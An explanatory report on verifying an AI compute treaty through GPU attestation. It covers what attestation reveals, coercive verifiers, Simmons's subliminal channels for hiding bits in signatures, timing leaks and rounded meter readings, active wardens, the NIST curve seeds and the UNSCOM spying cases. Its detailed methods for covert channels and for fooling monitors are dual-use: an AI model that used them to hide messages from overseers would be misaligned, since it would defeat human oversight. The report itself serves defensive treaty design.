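Suppose a treaty requires the 10,000 GPUs in one data center to run firmware that both states have approved. Before the treaty takes effect, inspectors from both sides record every chip's public key, and the two governments agree on a list of hashes for firmware versions 7 and 8. On a day it chooses, the third-party verifier sends out 10,000 different nonces.

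By the evening, 9,940 chips have passed by returning valid reports showing version 7 or 8. Another 45 have failed because they still run version 6, although their signatures are genuine, and 15 have not responded. The verifier gives the inspecting state these three totals without identifying the chips.

The inspecting state now has to decide whether the other 60 matter. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second each, roughly what an H100 achieves in practice, together they would take about 16 months to reach 10²⁴ operations, the strictest training limit among existing treaty proposals. A government might reasonably accept this and ask the host to update the 45 chips. It would be more concerned if the number of chips that did not respond grew every month.

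A real attestation report contains more than such a check needs. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the fields in the company's current attestation results, including an overall true or false, the nonce, the driver and firmware versions, the chip's model and unique identifier, and whether secure boot and debugging functions are on. An optional field identifies the GPU's links to the switches that connect it to other GPUs, which could help someone work out how the cluster is wired. None of the fields describes the program the chip is running.

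The table shows what each party would learn in the example, assuming the passport model and a verifier that passes on only totals. The last column covers a hidden monitor, meaning equipment or software that a rival has secretly placed at the same site.

| Information | Host | Third-party verifier | Inspecting state | Hidden monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many registered chips passed | Yes | Yes | Yes | If it can read the results |
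| Each chip's identity and firmware version | Yes | Yes | No | With administrator access |
| Wiring between the chips | Yes | Only if the agreed report includes it | No | Probably |
| Power use and network traffic | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Model weights, prompts and outputs | Yes, for its own models | No | No | If the machines leave them unprotected |
| Unregistered chips in the building | Yes | No | No | If it can reach their network or power supply |

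How much a hidden monitor can detect depends on where it is. A device on the power and network lines would measure how hard the machines were working and how much data moved between them. Ansari reports that software using such signals and readings from inside the servers has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. The operators in those cases were cooperating. Nobody has systematically tested the method against an operator trying to disguise its work, though a host that did not know about the monitor would have less reason to try.

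A monitor with administrator access to an unprotected server could go much further and copy a model's weights, users' prompts and the model's output. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Nvidia's Confidential Computing mode protects all of these while they are in use, even from the host's operating system. Software planted in that operating system would therefore get very little of the content, but a backdoor in the chip itself could bypass the protection.

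A count of chips with approved firmware provides very little information. It doesn't show whether the host is training a forbidden model, because a chip can run approved firmware while being used to break the treaty's training limit.

The firmware check is more useful as a basis for other claims. According to Ansari, the H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips. Their designers meant them for debugging, and anyone who controls the firmware may be able to falsify the counts. If attestation shows that the firmware is an approved version that reports the counts accurately, a signed count becomes much more believable. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses signed reports on the amount of computing, the data used in training and the way a cluster's chips are connected.

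These richer reports are mostly still research problems. Baker and colleagues envisage chips that log traces of their activity for confidential analysis. They say that confirming what code a chip ran, and where the model and data were, is still unsolved when the host may have deliberately obscured them.

### Where the judgment lies

The word "verifier" is confusing here because an attestation verifier does not do what arms control specialists mean by verification. It helps with monitoring and analysis, but the inspecting state's government had to judge whether the 60 missing or outdated chips in the example amounted to a violation.

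Similarly, in RFC 9334 the verifier appraises the evidence under one set of rules, and the relying party then appraises the result under its own. RFC 9334 distinguishes trustworthiness, which is a quality of a system, from trust: "Trust is a choice one makes about another system." Because relying parties apply their own rules, a result that satisfies one government could alarm another.

RFC 9334 gives the job of writing the verifier's rules to a "verifier owner", typically an administrator. Under a treaty, a joint commission would suit this role, because whoever controls the list of approved hashes can make every chip in a country pass or fail. If one side could remove a software version from the list on its own, it could put a rival that runs that version in breach overnight.

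Both governments have to establish trust in the verifier beforehand. *Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026) notes that under RFC 9334 (Birkholz et al.), a relying party either stores the verifier's key in advance or has the verifier first attest to its own condition. Because the host is sending the verifier details about its machines, it needs some assurance too, and the RFC allows it to demand the verifier's own attestation before releasing anything.

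Attestation under a treaty is a form of agreed monitoring. The host knows about the data collection and has accepted the procedure, but the purpose is still to give a rival information about the host's machines.

In 2024, CNAS used "verification" for AI chips to mean "the user of a chip making claims that are verifiable by another party", such as how much computing a training run used or which dataset. Because the user makes the claim, CNAS distinguished verification from secret monitoring of users and from backdoors. The chip's sealed-off environment would let the other party trust the claim without seeing the sensitive data behind it.

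This distinction is useful because a user who makes a claim must know about it. It is less informative about whether the user could have declined. In the same report, CNAS proposed operating licenses, under which a chip would stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renewed a key. They could refuse to renew it if, for example, the user had not taken part in a legally required verification process. A company that must report or lose the use of its chips still makes its own claims, but hardly voluntarily. A state is in a somewhat better position if it negotiated the penalty and can impose the same one on its rival.

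### When the verifier asks for too much

A host that fully understands the attestation procedure could still reveal more than it wanted to. *Privacy Framework for Remote ATtestation procedureS* (Ounsworth, Tschofenig and Lehmann, 2026) describes "coercive uses" of attestation, in which a malicious verifier or relying party extracts sensitive information that the device would not otherwise disclose. It argues that RFC 9334 treats attestation as a way for a device to prove its own trustworthiness and mentions only briefly that the party asking may be hostile. The paper is an early draft submitted to the IETF in June 2026, not a standard.

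The accompanying slides, Ounsworth, Tschofenig and Lehmann's *RATS Privacy Framework*, give two examples. In the first, a web service requests a phone's hardware details, then refuses to serve the phone because its maker has not paid a license fee. In the second, an attacker queries a security device for its firmware version, looks up the known flaws in that version, breaks in, and queries the device again to confirm that the attack worked.

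The second example is more worrying for arms control. From the firmware versions of 10,000 chips, a hostile state would learn which flaws to exploit and on which machines. If it then launched a cyberattack, it could use the next round of reports to see which machines it had hit. Attestation can therefore do harm even when it is open and the host has agreed to every report.

Ounsworth and colleagues separate three risks, according to who receives the information.

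- **The verifier.** It needs detailed evidence for its appraisal. The draft's remedy is for each device, or software acting for it, to keep a list of authorized verifiers and the kinds of information that each may request. The slides note that attestation under RFC 9334 currently has no concept of being authorized to see a claim.
- **The relying party.** It usually needs only a conclusion. If it wants to know whether a machine meets a standard, the verifier should answer "baseline satisfied" and leave out the list of software versions. The verifier should also tie each result to one recipient and one purpose.
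- **Eavesdroppers.** Others may intercept messages on the way or find copies in a server's logs. Ordinary network encryption protects the connection, and encrypting the evidence itself for the verifier also protects it from anyone who merely passes it along.

For especially sensitive facts, the draft recommends zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything more. A host could prove that its firmware meets a minimum version or is on an approved list without disclosing the exact version.

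A simpler technique, the hash chain, illustrates how this is possible. Suppose the third-party verifier has found that a chip runs version 7. It picks a random secret s, hashes it seven times and signs the final value, c. It then gives the host s and the signed c. To show the inspecting state that the version is at least 5, the host hands over the signed c and the result of hashing s twice. The inspecting state hashes that result five more times and checks that it gets c.

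A host with version 3 could not do this, because its c would be s hashed only three times. It would have to work backward from s to an earlier input, which is infeasible. The inspecting state learns that the version is 5 or later but not that it is 7. It could find the exact version by asking about 6, 7 and 8 in turn, so the treaty would also have to limit the questions it can ask.

None of these methods removes the first risk. Ounsworth and colleagues acknowledge that a treaty-style list of authorized recipients, or any other safeguard, can restrict and audit what the verifier learns, but that the verifier must still receive enough information to do its work.

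A verifier could reduce the exposure by running its checks inside a sealed environment, as Nvidia does with its cloud attestation service. Nvidia still collects the internet address and unique identity of each GPU the service checks, according to its privacy notice.

If the chip encrypts its evidence before the host sees it, the host also can't inspect what leaves its own building, a problem that matters more between states than between companies. The draft offers a way around this by allowing a separate "presenter" between the chip and the verifier. Software controlled by the host could fill this role, reading the unencrypted report, comparing it with the agreed list and only then encrypting it. Messages could still be hidden in the signature, which looks random even when the rest of the report is readable.

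With these protections in the treaty, the objection is weaker. The host would know each question and could refuse any that was not on the list, whereas the victim of a hidden monitor cannot refuse. O'Gara and colleagues also call for rules on what third parties may access and how they may act on it, since governments could otherwise use such mechanisms for surveillance. But the host's safety would depend on those rules and the verifier's conduct as well as on attestation.

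### What attestation misses

Attestation covers only the chips on the register. Baker and colleagues divide verification of an AI agreement into two tasks: confirming that declared computing complies with the rules, and confirming that no undeclared computing exists. Accurate reports from 10,000 registered chips help with the first task. They would not reveal another 10,000 in a building the host never declared, so an inspecting state would still want satellites, supply-chain records and other sources.

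Reports also contain only what the chips measure. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that Nvidia's hardware attestation does not establish a machine's physical location. A host could move a registered chip to another site without changing its firmware report, so checking the chip's location takes a separate test.

Everything else depends on the manufacturer's keys. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) warns that the protocol does not prevent a manufacturer and a spy agency from jointly producing valid attestations for a fake machine, though this would not necessarily let them read data in a genuine one. The problem is lopsided between the United States and China because American companies design most of the world's AI chips. If China were inspecting American data centers, it would have to consider that the US government could press an American chipmaker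 to certify false reports from them.

A register of individual keys narrows this risk, since a new fake chip's key would not be on it. The source of the keys also matters. Birkholz and colleagues explain that a factory can generate a key and copy it onto the chip, or the chip can generate the key internally and never release the private half. In the first case, the manufacturer may have a copy, which it could use to impersonate a registered chip or to frame the host by signing a report that showed forbidden firmware. The second method is safer, but the host and the inspecting state still have to trust that the chip works that way.

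Using two verifiers does not remove the need to trust chipmakers if both verifiers rely on them. Intel describes a system in which its own service works alongside Nvidia's, which checks the GPU. The two services are independent of each other but not of the companies that made the hardware.

Flaws and tampering can also defeat designs made in good faith. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* cites a past processor flaw that let attackers forge attestations using software alone. A host state also has physical access to its chips, and CNAS cautions that commercial versions of this technology are not typically built to resist attackers with such access. Scher and Thiergart point out that if the host extracted one chip's private key, it could pass off other chips as that one.

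As an intermediate step, CNAS suggests chips on which tampering leaves permanent marks. These could be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. Ansari also thinks making tampering visible is a more suitable standard than preventing it perfectly, and compares this to the approach of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. If the host had tampered with 100 of 10,000 chips and inspectors examined 300 at random, they would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one that had been tampered with. If the host had tampered with only 10, the chance would fall to about 26%. Random inspection is therefore good at detecting large-scale cheating, which matters most for training a large model. However, it requires site visits, even when remote attestation is in use.

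### Keys that have to last for years

The signatures may also weaken with time. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The statement does not name the algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell whether the weaknesses affect the signatures that AI chips use. The companies say that there is no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies now plan to switch their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, a step that had been several years away.

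Cryptography is harder to update on a chip than on a website. D'Onghia and Lioy observe that firmware has a long life and is difficult to update, and that the code that starts the chain of measurements is stored in memory that nobody can change. That permanence makes the code trustworthy, but it also means that a chip may be stuck with an outdated signature algorithm. They recommend a secure way to cancel old keys and install new ones, and designs that can switch between signature algorithms.

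The new signatures are larger, but this should not be a serious obstacle in a data center. At the sizes D'Onghia and Lioy list, one signature from each of 10,000 chips would total about 7 to 500 megabytes, depending on the algorithm. Chips already in use are a bigger problem because some may be unable to switch signature methods.

A broken signature method would cast doubt on old reports as well as new ones. If anyone could forge a chip's signature in 2032, a host accused of having cheated in 2028 could claim that the incriminating reports were forgeries. The verifier could guard against this by signing its archive again with a newer method before the old one failed. Encrypted evidence has a similar weakness, because an eavesdropper can store it now and read it if the encryption is later broken.

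A treaty would need to have a procedure for replacing keys in place before an emergency. New firmware has a new hash, so if the host installed an urgent security update before the joint commission approved it, all 10,000 chips would fail their next check.

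## How a truthful report can carry a hidden message

A rigged chip can hide a message in its choice of the signature at the end of a truthful report. The host can check every figure in the report before it leaves the building, but cannot tell why the signature is one string of digits rather than another. American engineers ran into this problem in the 1970s while designing equipment to check compliance with nuclear treaties.

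### Reports that the host can read but not write

The problem grew out of plans for a ban on all nuclear tests. An inspecting state would want to check compliance with sensors on the host's soil that sent their readings home. It would worry that the host might replace a suspicious reading with one that showed no test, while the host would worry that the sealed sensors were also sending something else, such as intercepted military radio traffic.

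Ordinary encryption deals only with the first worry. If the sensor encrypts its readings with a secret key, the host can neither fake them nor read them, and few governments would let a rival's equipment send coded messages from their territory. Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at the American nuclear weapons lab Sandia National Laboratories, worked on an alternative called message authentication without secrecy. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) explains the principle.

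The sensor adds a fixed pattern to each reading and encrypts the two together with a secret key. The host and the inspecting state share a second key, which can only decrypt. The inspecting state decrypts the message and checks for the pattern, which shows that the message is genuine. The host also decrypts the message and sees only the reading and the pattern. It cannot forge a message because it doesn't have the encryption key.

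In Simmons's example, the reading is 48 bits long (a bit is a 0 or a 1) and the pattern is 16 zeros, so the whole message has 64 bits. There are 2⁶⁴ possible encrypted messages, or ciphertexts, but only 2⁴⁸ of them decrypt to something that ends in 16 zeros. If the encryption is sound, the host can do no better than pick a ciphertext at random, and its chance of success is 2⁴⁸/2⁶⁴, or 1 in 65,536.

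The two keys have to be different. In older systems, one key both encrypts and decrypts, so a host that had the key in advance could forge readings. The inspecting state would have to hand over the key just after each message was sent, when anything hidden in the message had already left the country. Simmons thought this risk might be unacceptable for a long message. With two keys, the host can check each message before forwarding it.

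### Counting missiles in 1,000 silos

In 1978, the United States was considering a similar system for its own missiles. According to *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998), the system would have let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Soviet planners who did not know which silos were full would have to aim at all of them. The Soviets needed signed answers that they could verify and the Americans could not forge.

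The cryptography writer Klaus Schmeh retold Simmons's account on ScienceBlogs in 2018. Trucks would move 100 missiles and a number of dummy loads among the silos in a "shell game". Each silo would contain a sealed unit with missile sensors, a transmitter and a cryptographic module built by the Soviets. When the Soviets queried a unit, it would send back "missile" or "no missile", a code to prove that the reply was genuine, and a serial number that only the Americans could match to a silo. More than 100 "missile" replies would mean the United States had broken the limit.

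Experts had already approved this protocol when it reached Sandia, which was helping to design the hardware. Simmons noticed that the Soviet module might be able to choose its codes to carry extra information, such as where the missile was. Ten bits are enough to tell 1,000 silos apart, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The Americans could have read a truthful answer in full and still have given away the missile's location, which the arrangement was supposed to protect.

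The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, had worked on the protocol with the contractor TRW. The NSA accepted that Simmons's method worked in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent in practice. The United States never used the shell game, which Simmons attributed to its cost.

Some details of this story are doubtful. Simmons wrote his account about 20 years later and based its diagrams on notes he no longer understood. A reader told Schmeh that SALT II, the treaty in the story, did not require a cut in Minuteman missiles, and Schmeh suggests that Simmons may have confused the Minuteman with the MX, another American missile. *Alarming Soviet Developments*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, gives some support to the reader's doubt. It quotes a statement agreed alongside SALT II that treated one missile per launcher as normal, which is hard to reconcile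 with 100 missiles moving among 1,000 silos. The mathematics, though, works the same way for any missile.

### One hidden bit

Simmons's simplest example hides a single bit. The host believes the sensor has one secret encryption key, but it has two. For any reading, the two keys produce different ciphertexts, and both decrypt to that reading. The sensor uses the first key to send a 0 and the second to send a 1.

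If the sensor records a tremor of magnitude 3.1, the host decrypts the message, finds "magnitude 3.1" and 16 zeros, and passes it on. The inspecting state also decrypts it, then learns the extra bit by encrypting the same reading with each of the two keys to see which one produces the ciphertext it received.

Simmons called this a subliminal channel. The sensor sends one of two valid ciphertexts, and which one it sends conveys the hidden bit. The host does not know that there were two. Even a careful host can miss the bit, because the reading is true and the ciphertext contains no other text.

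The extra bit weakens the protection against forgery. It doubles the number of acceptable ciphertexts from 2⁴⁸ to 2⁴⁹, so a random forgery has a 1 in 32,768 chance of succeeding. Each further hidden bit doubles that chance. Hiding all ten bits of a silo's number in one message would raise it to 1 in 64, which an inspecting state would probably find too high. A device could instead hide one bit in each of ten messages and keep the chance at 1 in 32,768.

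Digital signatures let the inspecting state avoid even this drawback. In the two signature schemes that Simmons examined, a signed message was about three times as long as the message alone. One third was the message, one third authenticated it, and one third was unused. A device could fill the unused third with a hidden message as long as the visible one. J. M. Pollard broke one of the two schemes in the week after Simmons presented this work, but the general problem remained. By 1998, Simmons estimated that the most popular signature schemes could hide a couple of hundred bits. He also warned that any redundant information, such as the extra digits that correct transmission errors, might be abused in the same way.

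A couple of hundred hidden bits per report would be far too little to steal an AI model but enough to leak some smaller secrets. If 10,000 chips each signed one report a day with 200 hidden bits in it, they could leak 250 kilobytes a day. A large model's weights can fill a terabyte, and leaking that much would take about 11,000 years. But a 256-bit encryption key would fit into two reports. If the rival had already stolen a copy of the weights encrypted with that key, it could then decrypt them.

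To use this channel, a rival would have to rig the chips and see their signatures. Chinese regulators already suspect that Nvidia's chips have been rigged. If a third-party verifier passes on only its own signed result, the rival can get the hidden bits only through a source inside the verifier or by intercepting the chips' reports on their way to the verifier. Letting an inspecting state check every chip's signature itself would reopen the channel, though the state might have honest reasons for insisting on it.

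In the silo case, the United States would have known about the Soviet modules, agreed to the protocol and read each answer, but it would not have consented to the hidden second message because it would not have known about it. That message would have been covert monitoring inside an agreed verification scheme. A host that wants to allow only messages it can read therefore has to control the choices a device can make as well as the contents of its reports.

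### Taking away the choice

The most direct remedy is a signature method that allows only one valid signature for each message. In the toy version of RSA described earlier, for example, 29 is the only valid signature for the message 2. Many other methods, including the widely used ECDSA standard, use a fresh secret number for each signature, so the same message has a huge number of valid signatures.

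A device can also calculate the secret number from the message and its private key instead of choosing it freely. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, lists this "deterministic" signing among the improvements that have restored his confidence in this type of cryptography. Its weakness between rivals is that the host cannot check that the device followed the rule without the private key, which would also let the host forge reports. A signature from a device that broke the rule would pass the normal check. Getting the same signature twice for the same message wouldn't prove that the device followed the rule either, because it could hide the same bits both times. A method that accepts only one signature per message is therefore safer for the host than one that relies on the device to produce the right one.

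The other remedy is to let the device choose and then scramble its choice. Simmons had illustrated subliminal channels with two prisoners who exchange messages that a warden reads. Desmedt (1988), in *Subliminalfree Authentication and Signature*, proposed an "active warden", who also alters the messages, and suggested that the host country could take this role.

In a simplified version, the device may pick any digit from 0 to 9, and it picks 7 as a secret signal. The warden picks a digit at random, say 5, adds it to the 7 and passes on the last digit of the sum, which is 2. Because the warden was equally likely to pick any digit, the receiver can learn nothing about the 7 from the 2. Desmedt's warden does much the same, but multiplies very large numbers instead of adding digits. The receiver can still check that the message came from the real device, and the warden cannot forge one.

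In Desmedt's system, the receiver tests the device by sending it random questions, which could also carry hidden messages to the device. The nonce in remote attestation is one such question. It has to be unpredictable, so a host cannot tell an honest nonce from a coded instruction to a secret function in the chip.

In Desmedt's solution, the warden commits to some random bits before it sees the question. It sends the receiver an encrypted version of the bits, which it cannot change later. The receiver then sends its question. The warden combines the question with its bits, gives the result to the device, and reveals the bits so that the receiver can check what it did. Neither side can control the result. A host could ask for the same procedure with attestation nonces, and it still couldn't predict the nonce before the verifier sent its part.

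Desmedt points out several remaining gaps. A device can deliberately give a wrong answer, which makes the warden stop the exchange. The stop itself gives the receiver one bit of information, though the warden would notice the wrong answer. The device's maker could also hide information in the public key when publishing it, but only once, because the key stays the same. Desmedt thought this gap could in theory be closed too, but that doing so would be complicated.

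A larger drawback for a treaty is that the practical version of the system convinces only the receiver, and only during the exchange. To show allies a report months later, the inspecting state needs a lasting signature. Desmedt describes a version that produces signatures, in which the device and the warden each contribute to the random number, but he concedes it is less practical.

Scrambling the digits also doesn't control when a message leaves. A device could answer after 10 milliseconds to send a 0 and after 12 to send a 1. Desmedt refers to earlier work by Simmons on leaks of this kind. The host could defend against them by holding all reports and releasing them on a fixed schedule. This works well for a count of approved chips, but it conflicts with tests that infer a chip's location from how fast it answers. A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so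 one millisecond of added delay would make a chip look up to 100 kilometers farther away. The parties could instead run location tests separately and rarely, and accept that each may leak a few bits.

Measurements can also carry hidden messages. If a meter reports that a hall is drawing 812.43 kilowatts, the host can probably confirm the 812 but not the last two digits, so a rigged meter could use those digits to send a message. The treaty should therefore specify how far a device must round each figure before signing it.

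### Trusting only one's own part

All these methods protect the host from leaks, but the host also needs protection from false accusations. An inspecting state that knows the sensor's encryption key could forge an incriminating message, and if the host denied it, other governments could not tell who was lying.

Simmons addressed this problem in his 1988 paper *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*. His system chains together two or more authentication channels, and each participant "need only trust the part of the whole which he contributed". Nobody has to keep any of the data secret from anyone else.

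The United States, China and Brazil might each supply a data center with a module that adds its own code to every report, and a report would count only if all three codes were valid. The United States and Brazil could not forge a report together, because they would not have China's key. If China published its key to cast doubt on the reports, the other two codes would still protect them. In Simmons's system, only all the participants together could produce an undetected forgery, and none of them can reduce the others' confidence by acting alone.

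An outside arbiter can therefore be sure that the data are authentic, which is seldom possible with a spy's evidence. The host would also benefit, because it could use the same records to defend itself.

Simmons described the result as a complete technical solution after nearly two decades of development. It is complete for the problem as he defined it. He assumed that the sensors and the equipment around them already existed and worked, and considered only what someone might do to the data afterward, such as forging, altering or resending it. The codes show that a reading has not changed since it left the sensor, but not that the sensor measured the right thing.

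Chaining the codes together does not by itself stop a supplier from hiding bits in its own code, so the parties would still need signatures that leave the signer no free choice, or an active warden. Hidden circuits are harder to deal with. An extra component in a module could record nearby signals and send them out through tiny changes in the module's power use, without changing the report. With three modules in the building, three governments would have a chance to add one. Better protocols don't prevent this, so somebody has to examine the hardware, which is why some proposals would have rivals vet it jointly.

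### The seeds that nobody could explain

Designers also make choices that stay fixed in every device, such as the constants in a signature standard. If nobody explains those choices, people may suspect a backdoor even where there is none, as happened with the curves used in ECDSA.

NIST published a set of these curves in 2000, each with a "seed", an arbitrary number that anyone could hash to obtain one of the curve's constants. This was meant to reassure people, because a designer who wants a particular constant cannot work back from it to a seed. But a designer could try seeds until one produced a curve with a weakness that nobody else knew about. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the NSA had supplied the seeds "with no explanation or justification".

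Unofficially, Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee who died in 2023, recalled generating the seeds by hashing a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". This explanation did not help much because, according to *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Schneier, 2023), he had forgotten the wording when he tried to reconstruct the seeds to show that they were harmless.

Doubts about the NIST curves were "not without reason," as Cook (2026) writes in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, because the NSA did put a backdoor into Dual_EC, a random number generator that also has constants. Even before the curves existed, supporters of RSA had accused the NSA of planting a backdoor in another signature standard, as Koblitz and Menezes recount in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma*.

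Most specialists trusted the curves anyway. Koblitz and Menezes argued that the NSA was unlikely to have known of a weakness that other researchers had missed for more than 15 years. But in 2017, Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange described to them how the agency might have found a curve in a hypothetical weak class if it could choose among about 2⁷⁰ seeds.

On October 16, 2026, Anthropic announced that one of its internal Claude models had found the answer. It took less than half an hour, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026). The model ignored the story about the joke and tested random number generators common in the 1990s. In several seeds, the top bit of every 32-bit block was zero. This pattern was typical of one of those generators and had a 1 in 5,810 chance of arising by accident. The model then ran the generator backward and found that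 its starting values were clock times between May 1997 and April 1998.

Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the solution in 2023, wrote his own version of the program and got the same seeds. The seed for P-256, one of the most widely used curves, was the 1,842nd candidate in a run that started at 01:52:34 UTC on August 16, 1997.

This leaves very little room for a hidden design. The years 1997 and 1998 contained about 63 million seconds. Even if the NSA had been free to choose any of them, and any of the first 16 suitable candidates after each, it would have had about a billion options, or just under 2³⁰. The method Bernstein and Lange described would have drawn on a trillion times as many.

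NIST published only about half of the seeds that seem to qualify. Valsorda has found no good explanation for the missing ones, though his estimate already makes a generous allowance for them. Infobae reports that Anthropic could not account for the seed of one little-used curve or for the curves' base points.

The doubt lasted for over 20 years because nobody had kept a record of a very simple program. Robinson (2026), in *A Good Day for Cryptography*, observes that such doubt "chips away at trust", and Valsorda says the speculation harmed confidence in sound systems. A government examining chips from a rival's industry would find many more unexplained choices and have less reason to assume they were innocent.

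The designers of a treaty system could avoid much of this by recording where each constant came from. Better still, the two governments could produce the constants together, using sealed envelopes as in Desmedt's scheme. Each would commit to a random number before either revealed its own, and a hash of the two numbers would become the seed. Neither government could control the result, and anyone could repeat the calculation later. A repeatable calculation also settled the question of the NSA's seeds, so Valsorda could check Anthropic's answer himself, as could an engineer in Beijing or Moscow.

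## Who can serve as the third party

Valsorda could confirm Anthropic's answer about the NSA's seeds by repeating the calculation, which exposed no secrets. Reports from a data center's chips are more sensitive because a rival could use them to plan an attack. The host would not want to share them, and the rival would not simply trust the host's account of them. A third party could hold the raw reports and tell the rival only the result.

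It could also apply the same rule to both countries. If a firmware version had a flaw that let users falsify their reports, the third party would fail every chip that ran it, whether in Memphis or Inner Mongolia. Other governments might also believe its findings more readily than either rival's. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq failed to turn up weapons of mass destruction, Ifft concluded that most of the world would find respected international bodies more credible than any single country.

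### How three agencies handle what they learn

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Countries declare what they have, and the agency tests the declarations with its own inspectors, cameras and samples. The IAEA's *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021), a letter from Iran that the agency circulated, quotes their inspection agreement, which bars the agency from sharing what it learns with anyone except staff who need the information and its Board of Governors. The board, which consists of member states, judges whether countries have complied and can report those that have not to the UN Security Council. Iran can also ask inspectors to read especially sensitive design documents on its own premises, so that no copy goes to the agency's headquarters.

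The Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) also sends its own inspectors to check what countries declare. Its *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* requires inspectors to request only what they need and not to record unrelated things they see. The host can identify equipment, documents or areas that it considers sensitive and irrelevant to the inspection. Some photographs and plans stay locked up at the inspected site. A country gets at least 30 days' notice before a staff member is cleared to see its confidential data.

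OPCW members routinely receive one another's declarations, along with general reports on inspection results, and an Executive Council of member states considers suspected violations. If a secret leaks, a special commission can hear a dispute between the inspected country and the organization. But the organization is not liable for what its staff disclose, so the country might not be compensated, even for a valuable secret.

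The test-ban organization shares far more data. Its planned network of 337 facilities monitors for nuclear explosions underground, underwater and in the air, and all member states can get the measurements. Some countries analyze the raw data themselves, and others can ask the data center in Vienna for expert help, which is free within reasonable limits. The member states decide what the data mean, individually or through the treaty's governing bodies. Sharing seismic data is easier than sharing data about computers, because a record of a tremor reveals little else about the country where the station is.

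A chip treaty could share totals with every member, as is done with seismic data, and restrict individual reports to a few cleared specialists, as is done with a chemical company's secrets. For example, every member might learn that 9,940 of a data center's 10,000 chips had passed, but only the specialists could see which 60 had not.

Ifft cautions that any such body may know enough to say that a country has broken the rules, but should hesitate to say that a country has kept them, because governments may have withheld information and inspectors may have missed the relevant site.

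### The UN inspectors in Iraq

An international body can still be used for spying. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to rid Iraq of chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. National governments lent and paid for almost all of UNSCOM's headquarters staff and inspectors, according to *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a report by its successor, UNMOVIC. UNSCOM also depended on governments for equipment, and its money came from governments and frozen Iraqi assets.

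UNSCOM's remote cameras eventually covered more than 300 Iraqi sites. At first, inspectors drove out to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through relay stations that American technicians had built. According to a Washington Post report based on unnamed US officials and classified documents (Gellman 1999), the technicians were intelligence operatives who had hidden antennas in the relays to intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops. Aircraft and satellites have trouble picking up these messages because they travel in narrow beams.

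If this account is right, Iraq had agreed to the relays and the pictures were genuine, but the equipment also had a function that neither Iraq nor UNSCOM's chairman knew about. One official told Gellman that Washington did not want its access to depend on a multinational body that might change how that body operated. Officials said they had considered the danger of discrediting international inspections and judged discovery unlikely.

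Gellman's sources also said that the CIA had informed UNSCOM's American deputy head, Charles Duelfer, so that headquarters staff would not interfere. Duelfer did not return the newspaper's calls. He told Sutterlin in *Interview with Charles Duelfer* that the State Department had lent him to the UN. Whatever he knew, the loan meant that a senior UN official had a career in one of the governments that most wanted the data.

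A different eavesdropping operation is better established, because the Clinton administration admitted to it. UNSCOM wanted to overhear the Iraqi security services that were hiding weapons from it. Time reported that inspectors at first used scanners supplied by Israeli intelligence, which they carried in backpacks. In a press report reposted by Global Policy Forum, Scott Ritter, an American who led this work, said the UN ran the operation until the United States took it over in March 1998. Richard Butler, UNSCOM's chairman at the time, disputes much of what Ritter has said about the period.

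The US administration said it gave UNSCOM the intercepted material that bore on disarmament and kept the rest. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* also cites press reports that information about Saddam Hussein's security services helped Washington choose targets for air strikes in December 1998. The administration blamed Iraq for using the same units to guard both the weapons and the regime. That may well be true, but an operation with a legitimate purpose still gave one member state military intelligence on the host country.

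The story of the hidden antennas remains disputed. Springer points out in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that, unlike the admitted operation, the antennas were unknown to UNSCOM and had nothing to do with its mandate. US spokesmen would not comment directly. Rolf Ekeus, UNSCOM's first chairman, did not believe the story, because Iraqi agents were always taking the relay stations apart and would have noticed anything odd. But Gellman reported that UNSCOM's own technicians had detected unexplained radio bursts from the ground when American U-2 planes flew over.

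Butler was less sure than Ekeus. He told Scoblic (1999), in *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM*, that others had "credibly argued" that someone had added an extra circuit to UNSCOM's equipment, but that he did not know whether this was true. He knew that members of his staff from countries other than the United States had leaked reports to their own governments. According to The Irish Times' *America ‘exploited’ UN Iraq arms inspectors*, Ekeus later accused the United States and other powers of exploiting the inspection teams, including to track Saddam Hussein's movements. Ekeus was in a position to know, but his accusation does not confirm the claim about the antennas.

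### What the scandal changed

The inspections had already ended when the first detailed press reports of spying appeared in January 1999. Iraq had banned inspections on August 5, 1998, and the remaining monitoring on October 31, and UN staff left just before the American and British air strikes in December. But Iraq had complained for years that the inspectors were spies, and had barred the Americans among them for a time. Now it had evidence for part of the complaint, and Russia was calling for UNSCOM's abolition.

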